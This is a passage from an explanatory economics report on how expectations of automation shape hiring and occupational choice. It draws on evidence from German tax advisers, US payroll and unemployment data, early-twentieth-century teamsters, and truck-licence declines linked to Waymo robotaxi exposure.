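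The practices' plans to hire and dismiss people over the next three years did not change measurably. Brüll and colleagues also linked their answers to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements for April to August 2025 to see what the practices did afterwards. The information raised the chance of advertising a job by 0.15 percentage points, from 1.3 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.2 points, roughly a seventh of the usual rate.

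The advisers gave sensible reasons for keeping clerks whose work a computer could do. Clients want someone to explain things, and some still bring in boxes of loose receipts. The law fixes the prices of many tax services and reserves some filings for licensed advisers. A practice with faster clerks therefore cannot easily raise its prices, but it can serve more clients with the same staff.

The experiment tests a narrower kind of news than a demonstration of a new AI model. The institute's figures describe what computers could already do, and ordinary accounting software could do most of a clerk's tasks before generative AI appeared. Advisers who have used that software for years and still employ clerks know that jobs can remain even when computers could do most of the work. A credible forecast that AI would also answer clients' questions might have had a different effect. Among advisers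 who already used AI regularly, the information did slightly reduce plans to hire and plans to dismiss people.

### German managers in the summer of 2026

A broader German survey, published in November 2026, found that many employers expected AI to reduce their hiring. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 firms in manufacturing, information technology, media and business services between June and August, asking how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years.

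Almost two thirds of firms expected AI to have no effect on hiring. For entry-level staff, 31 percent expected to hire fewer people and 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25 percent expected to hire fewer and 10 percent expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had wrongly predicted that AI would increase hiring of experienced people, who could supervise it. The answers give only the direction of the change, so a few firms that hire many more people could offset many that each hire slightly fewer.

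Firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to keep falling were the most likely to think AI would reduce their entry-level hiring. Forty-two percent thought so, compared with 28.5 percent of firms whose revenue was neither rising nor falling steadily. These firms may turn to AI sooner to save on wages, and their managers may also be blaming AI for jobs they could not have afforded to fill anyway. The survey cannot show how much each explains the difference.

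Rost and Stephany also tested in an experiment what makes managers prefer AI to a new employee. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. Half read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data, and half that it required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the likelihood of using AI instead of hiring at 3.2 on average, about half a point higher than the second group. Managers therefore seem to consider the tasks as well as the job title, and a freeze on entry-level hiring would fall hardest on routine office work.

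### Why the evidence disagrees

Most of the executives Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed had changed their workforce in anticipation of AI, while the tax advisers in the experiment did not change their plans. This is partly because the survey asked what companies had done for any mixture of reasons, and the experiment measured the effect of one piece of information. An adviser who had already decided not to replace retiring staff would count as unchanged in the experiment.

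The owner of a nine-person tax practice also has no shareholders who might reward a layoff, and she works every day beside the people she would dismiss. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a practice that dismissed a good clerk might not have found another if the technology did not work as well as hoped.

The firms Rost and Stephany surveyed were also German, but almost a third expected to hire fewer beginners. These firms were larger, with a median of 38 employees, and answered more than a year later, after much better AI models had come out. Within the survey, larger firms expected more cuts. Among firms in information technology, media and business services with at least 100 employees, 43 percent planned to hire fewer entry-level staff because of AI. Size, or the bureaucracy and routine work that come with it, probably matters more than nationality.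 Nobody has repeated the information experiment among large publicly traded companies, where it would be most useful.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by AI exposure.

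Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, which fits the idea that firms cut hiring first. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and pay has hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of general job losses.

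Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns. Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Their sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that these jobs began to deteriorate too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. They used US unemployment benefit records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. People in exposed occupations, such as programmers and office staff, normally claim much less often than builders. From early 2022 that gap narrowed quickly, and in some later quarters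 it disappeared. Most of the change came before or around ChatGPT's release, and the rates levelled off afterwards.

The timing of the layoffs and hiring freezes matches other events. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms ended their pandemic hiring spree. A change in American tax law that year also made software developers more expensive to employ, because firms had to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. When Frank and colleagues included interest rates in their calculation, ChatGPT's release added almost nothing to the explanation.

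They found similar timing among graduates. In about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, and the difference appeared months before ChatGPT's release. But these graduates were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs generally, so AI exposure may not explain the difference.

Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Benefit records mostly cover people who lost a job, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that dismissals did not drive the decline. Graduates who are not hired usually cannot claim benefits, so they rarely appear in those records. The LinkedIn data cover graduates, but only for jobs that started by the end of 2024, and the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026.

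Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the decline. They don't explain as well why it continued, since rates had peaked long before the gap reached 19 percent. A weaker market for all new graduates may explain much of the decline, which would fit the smaller gap among occupations with similar education.

### Expecting AI or using it

Even if AI caused part of the gap, the payroll data cannot show whether employers were using it or only expecting to. Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that half of the apparent losses among young workers had already occurred by June 2023. They considered it implausible that firms had reorganized their work around ChatGPT within six months of its release. Their objection is strong against the claim that AI was already doing the work, but weaker against the claim that employers were anticipating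 it, because a manager can freeze hiring soon after hearing about ChatGPT.

Anticipation of AI cannot explain a decline in AI-exposed occupations that began in early 2022, when few managers had reason to expect ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues add that if employers had acted early on a correct forecast, these occupations should have weakened further as AI spread. The rate of unemployment claims in these occupations did not rise further through 2025.

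Anticipation also distorts comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that do not. One such study, which Frank and colleagues discuss, found that from 2023 employment of junior staff fell at firms advertising for generative AI specialists, relative to other firms. But firms without AI may also have stopped hiring because they expect to buy it, in which case the difference understates AI's effect on junior employment. Firms that recruit AI specialists are also likely to expect the most from the technology, so even a clear difference would not show that AI was doing the work of junior staff.

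A better test would record each firm's expectations and the tools it used in the same month, then follow its hiring. Brüll and colleagues come closest because they asked about expectations and AI use and then looked at job advertisements, but they studied a small and unusual industry.

### When firms change their minds

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had gone too far in cutting customer service costs, according to People Matters, citing Bloomberg. He later said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna's AI assistant could handle many conversations, but the company had misjudged how much customers would mind losing the option of talking to a person. Companies can therefore cut staff too far after they deploy AI, as well as in anticipation of it.

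There is little evidence beyond single companies. In a survey of 1,000 business leaders published in April 2025, 55 percent of the firms that had laid people off because of AI said they had made wrong decisions, according to Faisal Hoque. Those firms did not necessarily rehire anyone, since a leader may regret choosing the wrong department or paying too much severance. Payroll records could show how often companies that blamed AI for layoffs later refilled the same posts.

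The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. Angelo (2026) reports that 80 percent had reduced their workforce, but that these companies earned no higher return on their investment than the others. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) suggests that this is because layoffs make the remaining staff hostile to AI. In his research with colleagues, the staff's attitude was one of the strongest predictors of whether AI made a firm more productive. Companies that cut jobs to pay for AI may therefore get less out of it.

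Reversing a layoff is expensive. In the earlier example, a firm that dismisses a trained employee two years too early loses the $20,000 she would have brought in, and then has to spend $40,000 if it needs to replace her. Ending a hiring freeze costs much less at first, because the firm can start advertising again. The damage appears later, when it needs people with five years' experience. A single firm can recruit them from its competitors, but if most firms in an industry stopped training beginners at the same time, there will be too few experienced people for all the firms.

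## Horse-wagon drivers before the motor truck, 1900 to 1920

Workers, like employers, can act on a forecast. A young man choosing a trade in 1912 might have avoided driving horses because he expected motor trucks to replace them. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of what happens to an occupation when many people think this way, and tests it on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. Motor trucks did arrive, so the years of expecting them have a clear end.

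### Why a threatened job has to pay more

In the model, people work for two periods, young and old. They choose an occupation when young, and in the simplest version they can never leave it. At first, nothing threatens the occupation. Then people learn that a new technology may come, though nobody knows when, a stage the economists call "anticipatory dread". In the aftermath, the technology has arrived and employers permanently need fewer workers.

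Suppose a young worker will choose driving only if he expects to earn 200 over the two periods. Without a threat, a wage of 100 in each period is enough. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the technology arrives before the second period and cuts the second wage to 50. If w is the wage while the threat lasts, he needs

w + 0.8w + 0.2 × 50 = 200

which gives a wage of about 105.6. The extra 5.6 is the obsolescence rent, the additional pay that workers demand to enter an occupation they expect to disappear. It does not make the young worker better off on average, since he still expects 200. He earns 211 if the technology stays away and 156 if it comes. With an even chance of arrival, the wage would have to be 116.7.

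Pay rises because young people stay away and employers compete for those who remain. If employers would hire 1,000 drivers at a wage of 100, and ten fewer for each extra 1 in pay, they hire only 944 at 105.6. The number of drivers therefore falls before the technology has replaced any of them. Workers in the model care only about average earnings, but people who dislike risk would demand a larger rent.

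Pay drops sharply when the technology arrives, because employers need fewer drivers and the older ones cannot leave. It recovers somewhat as they retire and few young people replace them. In the example, pay would climb back to 100, since nobody would become a driver for less. In the full model, people differ in how much they dislike the work, and the few drivers employers still need are those who mind it least, so pay settles below its original level.

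### Why older workers come in

To explain workers' ages, the model allows some people to change jobs between the two periods, after they have seen whether the technology has arrived. An older worker who could earn 100 elsewhere gains by driving for 105.6, because he will retire before the next period's wage matters. A young worker at the same wage still faces the risk that the technology will arrive. The occupation therefore ages because fewer young people and more older people enter it.

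The rent is smaller when the job is easier to leave. If half of all workers can change jobs between the periods, the wage in the example only has to be about 103.6. If everyone can, the rent disappears because nobody risks being stuck. When many but not all workers can move, the occupation may even employ more older people than before the threat.

This theory explains why a man of 55 would take up the trade for the first time. A simpler theory, that young people stop joining and older workers stay because their experience is worth little elsewhere, can explain why the workforce of any declining occupation ages, but not why older workers enter it.

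### When trucks became foreseeable

Thomas Edison said in 1895 that motors in the carriages and trucks of every large city were only a question of time. An American business bought the first commercial truck in 1897. Engineers had shown by then that a truck could be built, but for years it was unclear whether it could haul local freight more cheaply than horses. Manufacturers had not settled on steam, electric or petrol power, and most roads were too poor for heavy vehicles.

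Cavounidis and colleagues searched the magazine *Scientific American* to find out when readers would have taken trucks seriously. They found six relevant articles from 1901 to 1910, five of them very short, and 96 from the following decade, almost all about recognisable trucks. In a 1913 cost comparison, horses still went further on a dollar than a petrol truck of the same size, but an electric truck went further than either.

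The First World War settled whether trucks would replace horse wagons. Britain and France bought large numbers of American trucks, the US Army ordered its own, and many of these trucks went to civilian buyers after the war. A magazine writer estimated in 1918 that the war had advanced trucks by perhaps twenty years.

From this history, the economists place the start of the threat at about 1910 and the arrival of the truck at about 1919. The first date is less certain. In the newspapers they read, writers mostly doubted until the war ended that trucks would replace horses, and in 1915 a Boston paper was still discussing a mix of the two. Many teamsters may not have felt threatened until 1917 or 1918.

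### Fewer teamsters

The economists counted teamsters in the complete American census records, using each man's own description of his job where the official codes were inconsistent.

| Year | Teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75 percent | not available |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38 percent | about 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07 percent | just over 1 million |
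| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47 percent | about 3.5 million (1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17 percent in the 1910s, when the theory predicts a modest decline, and by about half in the 1920s. The 1910s figure depends on who counts as a teamster. It is about 5 percent in the official census report, and it was 20 percent in the first draft of the study, by Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2022), which used small census samples and a different definition. All three counts show a collapse in the 1920s.

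Trucks may have directly caused part of the earlier fall. By 1920 there were nearly three registered trucks for every remaining teamster, so some employers must already have replaced their horses. The census was taken only every ten years, so it cannot show whether the men left before 1917, when trucks were still few, or after the war.

### Who joined and who left

The evidence on age is stronger. Researchers have matched millions of men from one census to the next, which shows who became a teamster and who stopped being one. Cavounidis and colleagues used the moves into and out of the job between 1900 and 1910 as the baseline for later decades.

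Men who were 20 in 1910 and worked in another job were about 66 percent as likely as normal to be teamsters ten years later. Teamsters of the same age were about 80 percent as likely as normal to have stayed in the job. Both percentages rose with age and passed 100 among the oldest men, who were more likely than in the previous decade to become or remain teamsters, although the work was physically hard. In the 1920s both rates fell below normal at every age.

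Older men might have changed jobs differently in the 1910s whatever their trade. To check, the economists did the same calculation for general labourers, the group with which teamsters most often exchanged workers. Demand for labourers did not collapse, so their rates roughly indicate what would have happened to teamsters without the truck. Those rates hardly varied with age, except that older men entered somewhat more often in the 1910s.

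The comparison covers only men who already had a job and were at least 16 at the earlier census, so it misses many boys choosing their first job, to whom the theory applies best. It also uses 1900 to 1910 as its baseline, although the occupation had already begun to age in that decade, which the economists take as an early sign of the threat. If teamsters were already reacting to trucks, the comparison understates the effect; otherwise, something else was making the occupation older.

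### Higher pay, then a sharp fall

The economists measured wages using the weekly rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from unions for drivers of two-horse wagons. Five cities had complete records from 1913 to 1931: Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco. The economists compared these rates with rates in trades that had similarly low pay in the 1890s, including carpenters, painters and building labourers.

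Teamsters' relative pay began to rise in 1917. By 1919 it was 8.1 percent higher than in 1913 to 1916, though the increase is only marginally significant. It then dropped 19.8 percent in one year, to more than a tenth below the 1913 to 1916 level, and never clearly recovered.

The rise and fall match the theory, but the records start too late for a full test. The bureau collected no data on teamster wages between 1901 and 1912, so nobody can compare pay before and after the threat appeared. The benchmark years, 1913 to 1916, fall within the period when the economists think the threat already existed. If they are right, pay may already have included some rent by 1913, which the 8.1 percent figure leaves out.

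The two-period example gives a rough check on whether a rent of this size is plausible. If pay was 108.1 during the threat and fell to about 87 when trucks came, a worker who needed 200 over the two periods must have put the chance of their arrival at about three in four. That is high but not absurd, since each period in the model stands for half a working life. Wage rates leave out drivers who lost their jobs. If workers feared unemployment as well as lower pay, a smaller chance of trucks arriving would justify the same rent.

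### Unions, the war and other work

A strong union could also have raised pay. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters had a reputation for militancy, and the wage figures are union rates. But even in 1920 its membership, which included workers in other occupations, was less than 30 percent of the number of teamsters. Its president, Daniel Tobin, wrote in 1915 that unions could not expect higher wages every year. The results also hold without Chicago, where independent unions were the most aggressive and some had ties to gangsters. Young teamsters were also leaving more often than usual, which is odd if a union was simply making the job better.

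The war is a more serious rival explanation, because pay rose while America was fighting and just after. Military supplies needed hauling, which could have increased demand for teamsters. Cavounidis and colleagues used railway freight to measure how much there was to haul. Freight was flat from 1916 to 1920, except for a dip in 1919, the year teamsters' pay peaked. This is reasonable evidence against a boom in haulage, although railway tonnage measures local deliveries only indirectly.

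The freight figures cannot rule out that a shortage of workers raised teamsters' pay. Unskilled labour became scarce when the army took millions of young men and immigration from Europe nearly stopped. That would raise teamsters' pay compared with that of carpenters or electricians, but not compared with that of other unskilled men. Teamsters' pay followed the predicted pattern when compared with most of the individual trades but not with building labourers, an exception the economists mention only in a footnote. The exception suggests that part of the increase was common to unskilled work in general.

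Young men might also have left because better jobs attracted them, not because they feared theirs would disappear. Truck driving was the obvious choice, since it used a teamster's knowledge of city streets and skill at loading.

| Age at the later census | Became truck or tractor drivers, 1910 to 1920 | Became truck or tractor drivers, 1920 to 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 35 | 5.3 percent | 12.8 percent |
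| 36 to 45 | 4.3 percent | 11.2 percent |
| 46 to 55 | 3.3 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 56 to 65 | 2.1 percent | 4.9 percent |

The percentages are shares of the men who left teamster work for another occupation. Younger men were more likely to move to jobs using the new technology, and older men more often went into farming or general labour. But in the 1910s only about one in twenty of the youngest men who left became truck drivers, so truck driving cannot explain much of why they left. Factories and other growing businesses could have attracted young labourers just as easily, yet the labourer workforce did not age in the same way.

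The evidence on age supports the theory well, but the evidence on pay is weaker. The war probably raised teamsters' pay whether or not they feared the truck, and the records are not enough to separate the effect of the war from the effect of that fear.

### Dressmakers and milliners

An earlier version of *Obsolescence Rents*, by Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2023), also covered dressmakers and milliners (hat makers). In the late nineteenth century, American women bought made-to-measure dresses and hats from small shops, most of them owned by women. The dressmakers and milliners were skilled workers who could cut cloth to fit a particular customer. In 1913 an expert milliner earned $10 to $12 a week and a designer $40 to $75, while a two-horse teamster earned $10 to $17. Dressmakers and milliners had therefore invested more in their trade than wagon drivers had, and stood to lose more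 if it disappeared.

Department stores spread after 1890, and factories began to make women's clothes on a large scale in the early 1900s. The economists date the threat of ready-made clothing to between 1900 and 1910 and its arrival to the following decade.

| Year | Dressmakers and milliners | Share of employed women |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 202,871 | 5.28 percent |
| 1900 | 409,403 | 8.21 percent |
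| 1910 | 434,791 | 5.24 percent |
| 1920 | 234,790 | 2.76 percent |
| 1930 | 149,172 | 1.37 percent |

The workforce aged while still growing slightly. The share of employed 25-year-old women working in these trades fell from 8.59 percent in 1900 to 5.01 percent in 1910, while the share among employed women over 55 fell only from 5.27 to 4.82 percent. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a short summary of the study, describes this as the same trend seen among teamsters.

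The evidence here is much weaker than for the teamsters. There are no consistent wage records, so nobody can say whether the threat raised pay. The individual census records for 1890 are also missing, so the economists could not calculate who normally entered and left. The workforce could therefore have aged entirely because young women chose other work, even if no older women joined.

The census may exaggerate the change. The recorded number of employed women rose by two thirds between 1900 and 1910, then by less than 3 percent over the next ten years. This uneven growth suggests that census takers used a broader definition of women's work in 1910. If many of the added women were young and worked on farms, the share of employed young women who were dressmakers would have fallen even if none had avoided the trade.

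### What changed in the 2024 version

The 2024 version omits the dressmakers and adds the comparison with labourers and a proof that a threatened occupation can end up with more older workers than before. The teamster counts and the pattern of entry and exit are unchanged. Cavounidis (2025) still lists the study as a working paper in his CV, so the results may change again.

In place of the dressmakers, they studied modern occupations that computers might take over. They used Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely each occupation was to disappear by 2030. To leave out jobs that computers had already damaged, they kept 152 occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013 and had lost no more than 18 percent of their workers by 2019.

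Among these, employment in an occupation certain to be computerised grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in one with no risk. Weekly earnings grew about 0.2 points a year faster, and the average age of workers rose by about nine months more over 14 years. A fall in demand for these workers would have lowered both employment and pay, so the combination of slower employment growth and faster pay growth suggests that workers were avoiding the occupations at risk.

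When the economists controlled for each worker's age, education and similar details, the effect on earnings over the full period shrank by more than half and was no longer significant, although it remained strong after 2013. The effect could also have other causes, such as the minimum wage increases in many American states in those years, since the jobs ranked as most at risk were mostly low-paid. The study cannot show what the workers believed, and few of them are likely to have read the estimates.

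### Rising pay as a warning

People usually take rising pay as a sign that an occupation has a good future, but the theory gives a reason to check the number and age of the workers as well.

| What is happening | Pay | Number of workers | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is growing | Rises | Rises | Mostly young |
| Workers expect demand to collapse | Rises | Falls | Fewer young, more older |
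| Demand has collapsed | Falls | Falls | Few of any age |

GBH (2024) quotes economist Kevin Lang on the signs of a threatened job: "The wages should be rising, and we should see the occupation getting older." This combination is a warning sign but not proof, because a licensing rule that keeps beginners out or a war that takes young men away can have the same effect. The pay of today's truck drivers or radiologists can't be interpreted this way without first ruling out such causes.

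The same check helps explain the fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in jobs exposed to AI. If young people had mainly been avoiding these jobs out of fear, pay should have risen, but it hardly changed. A drop in vacancies explains this better, although young people could also have been avoiding the jobs, with the two effects on pay cancelling out.

Expectations also distort measurements of the damage a technology does. About half the teamsters' jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1930, but the loss since 1910 was 58 percent, so a study that starts in 1920 understates the damage. A study that measures pay from its 1919 peak overstates it. Teamsters' pay fell by a fifth from that peak relative to other trades, but part of the fall only reversed the extra pay they had gained since 1916.

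## Truck drivers and the self-driving vehicles that came late

American truck drivers have faced a threat much like the one the teamsters did. Since about 2016, companies and experts have told them that self-driving vehicles would soon take over the highways, often giving dates. Most of those dates have passed, and at the end of 2026 humans still drive nearly all American trucks. Even so, some people seem to have avoided the job because of these predictions.

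### Forecasts and what was on the road

In August 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars carrying paying passengers by 2021. A year later the US National Academies expected self-driving vehicles to be widespread by the mid-2020s, with large effects on the jobs of long-haul drivers (Salman 2025, *End of the Road?*). In 2018 Uber's self-driving unit predicted about 1 million self-driving trucks by 2028, each with twice the capacity of a human-driven truck (The Truth About Cars 2018, *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim*). Uber dropped its truck project that summer and sold the rest of the unit to a rival, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

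Forecasts of job losses also varied widely. A report covered by Automotive Fleet warned that driverless trucks could displace over two million American and European drivers, even if the news discouraged people from becoming drivers. The sociologist Steve Viscelli objected that such studies counted nearly all of America's 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers, including those who make local deliveries or handle special equipment. He estimated that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were most at risk, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*.

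| Date | Driverless taxis open to the public in the US | Driverless trucks on US highways |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo's trial in three suburbs of Phoenix | No regular service |
| 2021 | Phoenix suburbs and a pilot in San Francisco | No regular service |
| 2024 | Parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | No regular service |
| December 2025 | Waymo in several cities | Ten Aurora trucks |
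| September 2026 | Waymo in 13 or 14 cities, depending on who counts | Aurora planned 200 by the end of the year |

Alphabet's Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with Waymo service, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 357,000 a week. Its cars there drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

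Trucks are much further behind. Aurora had five driverless trucks in the autumn of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), and ten in December. It then cut the fleet to prepare for a new model, as it explained in its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The early trucks also carried a human observer because a partner had asked for one, and Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the new model would run without one. By June 2026 Aurora's self-driving trucks had covered 440,000 miles (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), a distance four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year.

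The new trucks started work in the summer. Other companies were expanding too. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas by October. Even if Aurora reached its target of 200 trucks, the number would have to grow 5,000-fold in two years to match Uber's forecast.

### Why a driverless taxi might worry a truck driver

Danial Salman, a finance researcher at the University of Washington, studied whether people avoided truck driving because they saw or heard about self-driving cars. His argument starts from a comparison of two jobs. A worker prefers truck driving if

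truck wage / (r + δ) ≥ other wage / r − cost of switching

where r is the interest rate and δ is the yearly chance, in the worker's own opinion, that the trucking job will disappear.

Suppose truck driving pays $50,000 a year, another job pays $40,000 and r is 5 percent. Without any threat, a lifetime of truck driving is worth $1 million and the other job $800,000. If the worker thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that trucks will drive themselves, truck driving is worth only about $714,000, and a newcomer should choose the other job. A driver who would lose $100,000 by switching should stay, because the other job is then worth only $700,000 to him. (The formula exaggerates the risk by assuming that a displaced driver never earns anything again.)

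Salman used driverless taxis because people could see them on the street years before driverless trucks existed. According to *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality* (D'Agostino, 2026), California has banned autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds for about a decade and in 2026 was considering whether to lift the ban. Drivers there could ride in driverless cars while driverless trucks were still banned.

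Self-driving taxis are imperfect evidence about self-driving trucks. City streets have more pedestrians and junctions than highways, so a truck driver who rides in a Waymo might conclude that highways will be easy to automate. But a loaded truck needs much more distance to stop than a car, and a company that carries passengers across San Francisco may have no plans to haul freight. Salman's results depend on drivers having seen the taxis as a threat to their own jobs.

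### Licences in California

California's licensing agency gave Salman the number of active licences in each zip code for every year from 2012 to 2025. He counted Class A commercial licences, which allow people to drive tractor-trailers. About 550,000 of the state's 28 million licence holders had one in 2024. As Waymo's service spread, he compared the zip codes on its maps with zip codes in the same county that it did not serve.

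Before Waymo arrived, the share of licences that were Class A followed similar trends in the areas it would later serve and in the others. Afterwards, it fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in the served areas relative to the others. Among the served areas, those with more Waymo trips from 2022 to 2024 had lower shares in 2025, though the link weakens once Salman accounts for differences between counties and residents.

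The fall is surprisingly large. Class A licences make up 2.8 percent of all licences in the average Californian zip code, and the fall is between a fifth and a third of that share. Drivers who leave the trade usually let their licence expire, so the number of active licences should change slowly.

Waymo also chose where to operate, and it may have preferred places that truck drivers were already leaving, for example because rents were rising. Salman controls for income, education, age and population density but cannot rule this out. He therefore turned to a state where Waymo had no service.

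### Friends who live near robotaxis

New York's records show when the state issued each licence and the holder's age, sex and zip code. Between 2015 and 2023 it issued 211,147 of the Class A licences on file. To identify which New Yorkers were likely to have heard about Waymo from people they knew, Salman used a Facebook index that measures how likely a user in one zip code is to be friends with a user in another.

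For each New York zip code, he calculated what share of the total strength of its links across the country went to places with Waymo service. If a zip code's links total 100 and 2 of them go to the served parts of Phoenix, its friend exposure is 2 percent. When Waymo starts in San Francisco, a zip code with another 3 points of links there rises to 5 percent, while one with no friends there does not change, even though nobody in either zip code has moved or seen a driverless taxi at home.

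Salman compared zip codes within the same county and tracked each one over time. Where friend exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between zip codes), the Class A share of newly issued licences was 0.23 percentage points lower the next year, a difference equal to 9 percent of the average share. Among people aged 42 or younger, the share was 0.41 points lower. This would make sense if people with the longest careers ahead of them worry most, but younger people may also see more about self-driving cars online.

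The 2017 launch in the Phoenix suburbs had little clear effect on the following year's licences. Licences fell more sharply after the 2021 launch in San Francisco, dropping about 0.3 points in zip codes with above-average exposure relative to the rest of their county. New Yorkers have more friends in San Francisco than in the Phoenix suburbs, so news from San Francisco probably reached them faster.

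The licence counts include renewals, so Salman cannot fully separate people who never started driving trucks from drivers who quit. He thinks the first group accounts for most of the change.

### Hours, mortgages and drink

Salman found some evidence in census surveys on drivers who stayed in the job. Where friend exposure was one standard deviation higher, drivers worked about 12 minutes more a week and earned about 2.6 percent more. Twelve minutes is less than half a percent of their average week, so most of the difference in earnings probably came from higher hourly pay. The theory of obsolescence rents predicts extra pay for jobs with a doubtful future, and the teamsters' wages rose in the same way.

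Salman suggests that drivers worked longer to build up savings. They were also slightly less likely to have a mortgage, which is consistent with wanting to avoid fixed payments, but this result is only weakly significant. The figures on hours and pay reflect only Waymo's early service around Phoenix, which had hardly affected licences in New York.

He also looked for signs of anxiety in what drivers bought. A market research firm gives households scanners to record their shopping, and 2,365 of these households were headed by a man in a driving-related job. After Waymo's San Francisco launch, the driving households in more exposed areas spent $2.60 more a month on alcohol and tobacco, a rise of 15 percent. Their total spending did not change measurably, and households in other kinds of work showed no such increase.

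This is the weakest part of the study. Only about half the people in that job category drive for a living, and the rest include factory workers. The scanners record only purchases for home use, so someone who switches from drinking in bars to drinking at home appears to be drinking more.

### What friendship links may also capture

Friends in San Francisco might pass on other news that puts people off truck driving. To test this, Salman chose places without driverless taxis that resembled the served areas in population, age, education, race, income and density. Friendship links to these places did not predict a significant fall in Class A licences. This is good evidence that links to big, prosperous cities in general do not explain the result.

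The test cannot separate Waymo's effect from the effects of other unusual features of San Francisco. The comparison places did not need to have a technology industry, so friends there would have had less to say about AI in general. Zip codes with more friends in the served areas also had more graduates and higher incomes, and in 2021 and 2022 the pandemic was changing where people lived and worked. Salman accounts for these differences year by year as far as census data allow.

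Another difficulty is that he measures Class A licences as a share of all licences, so the share falls if more people get ordinary ones. In December 2019 New York began issuing ordinary licences to immigrants without legal status, which may have raised the total more in some neighbourhoods than others. In California the number of Class A licences fell as well as their share, but he does not report whether the number fell in New York.

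The strongest support comes from Class B licences, which cover buses and smaller trucks. Class B drivers spend more of their time loading, inspecting vehicles and dealing with customers, so self-driving technology threatens them less. Class B licences did not fall with friend exposure once Salman followed the same zip codes over time and allowed for differences between them. A general move away from manual jobs, or a jump in ordinary licences, should have reduced the Class B share as well.

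### The estimate of 180,000 drivers

Salman calculates that if the 9 percent fall in New York applied to all of the roughly 2 million Americans who drive heavy trucks, a rise of one standard deviation in friend exposure would mean about 180,000 fewer drivers. That would equal about 60 percent of the number of long-distance drivers Viscelli considered most at risk.

The calculation applies a fall in newly issued licences to the whole workforce. New York licences last eight years, so only about an eighth come up for renewal each year. A 9 percent fall in one year's licences would reduce the total by about 1 percent, or about 22,000 drivers nationwide. The number of licences issued would have to stay that low for eight years for the reduction to reach 180,000.

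His own national data also suggest a much smaller number. In census surveys from all states, a one-standard-deviation rise in friend exposure was associated with a 1.2 percent fall in the share of people working as drivers. For 2 million drivers, that is a drop of 24,000. The true effect may be larger, because the surveys end in 2021 and include local drivers.

Both estimates compare more and less exposed groups, so they leave out the effect of news that reached everyone, such as television reports about driverless trucks. They also miss drivers from less exposed areas taking the jobs that others turned down. The evidence that some people avoided truck driving is fairly good, but the national number could be much higher or lower than 180,000.

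### Drivers who were worried and stayed

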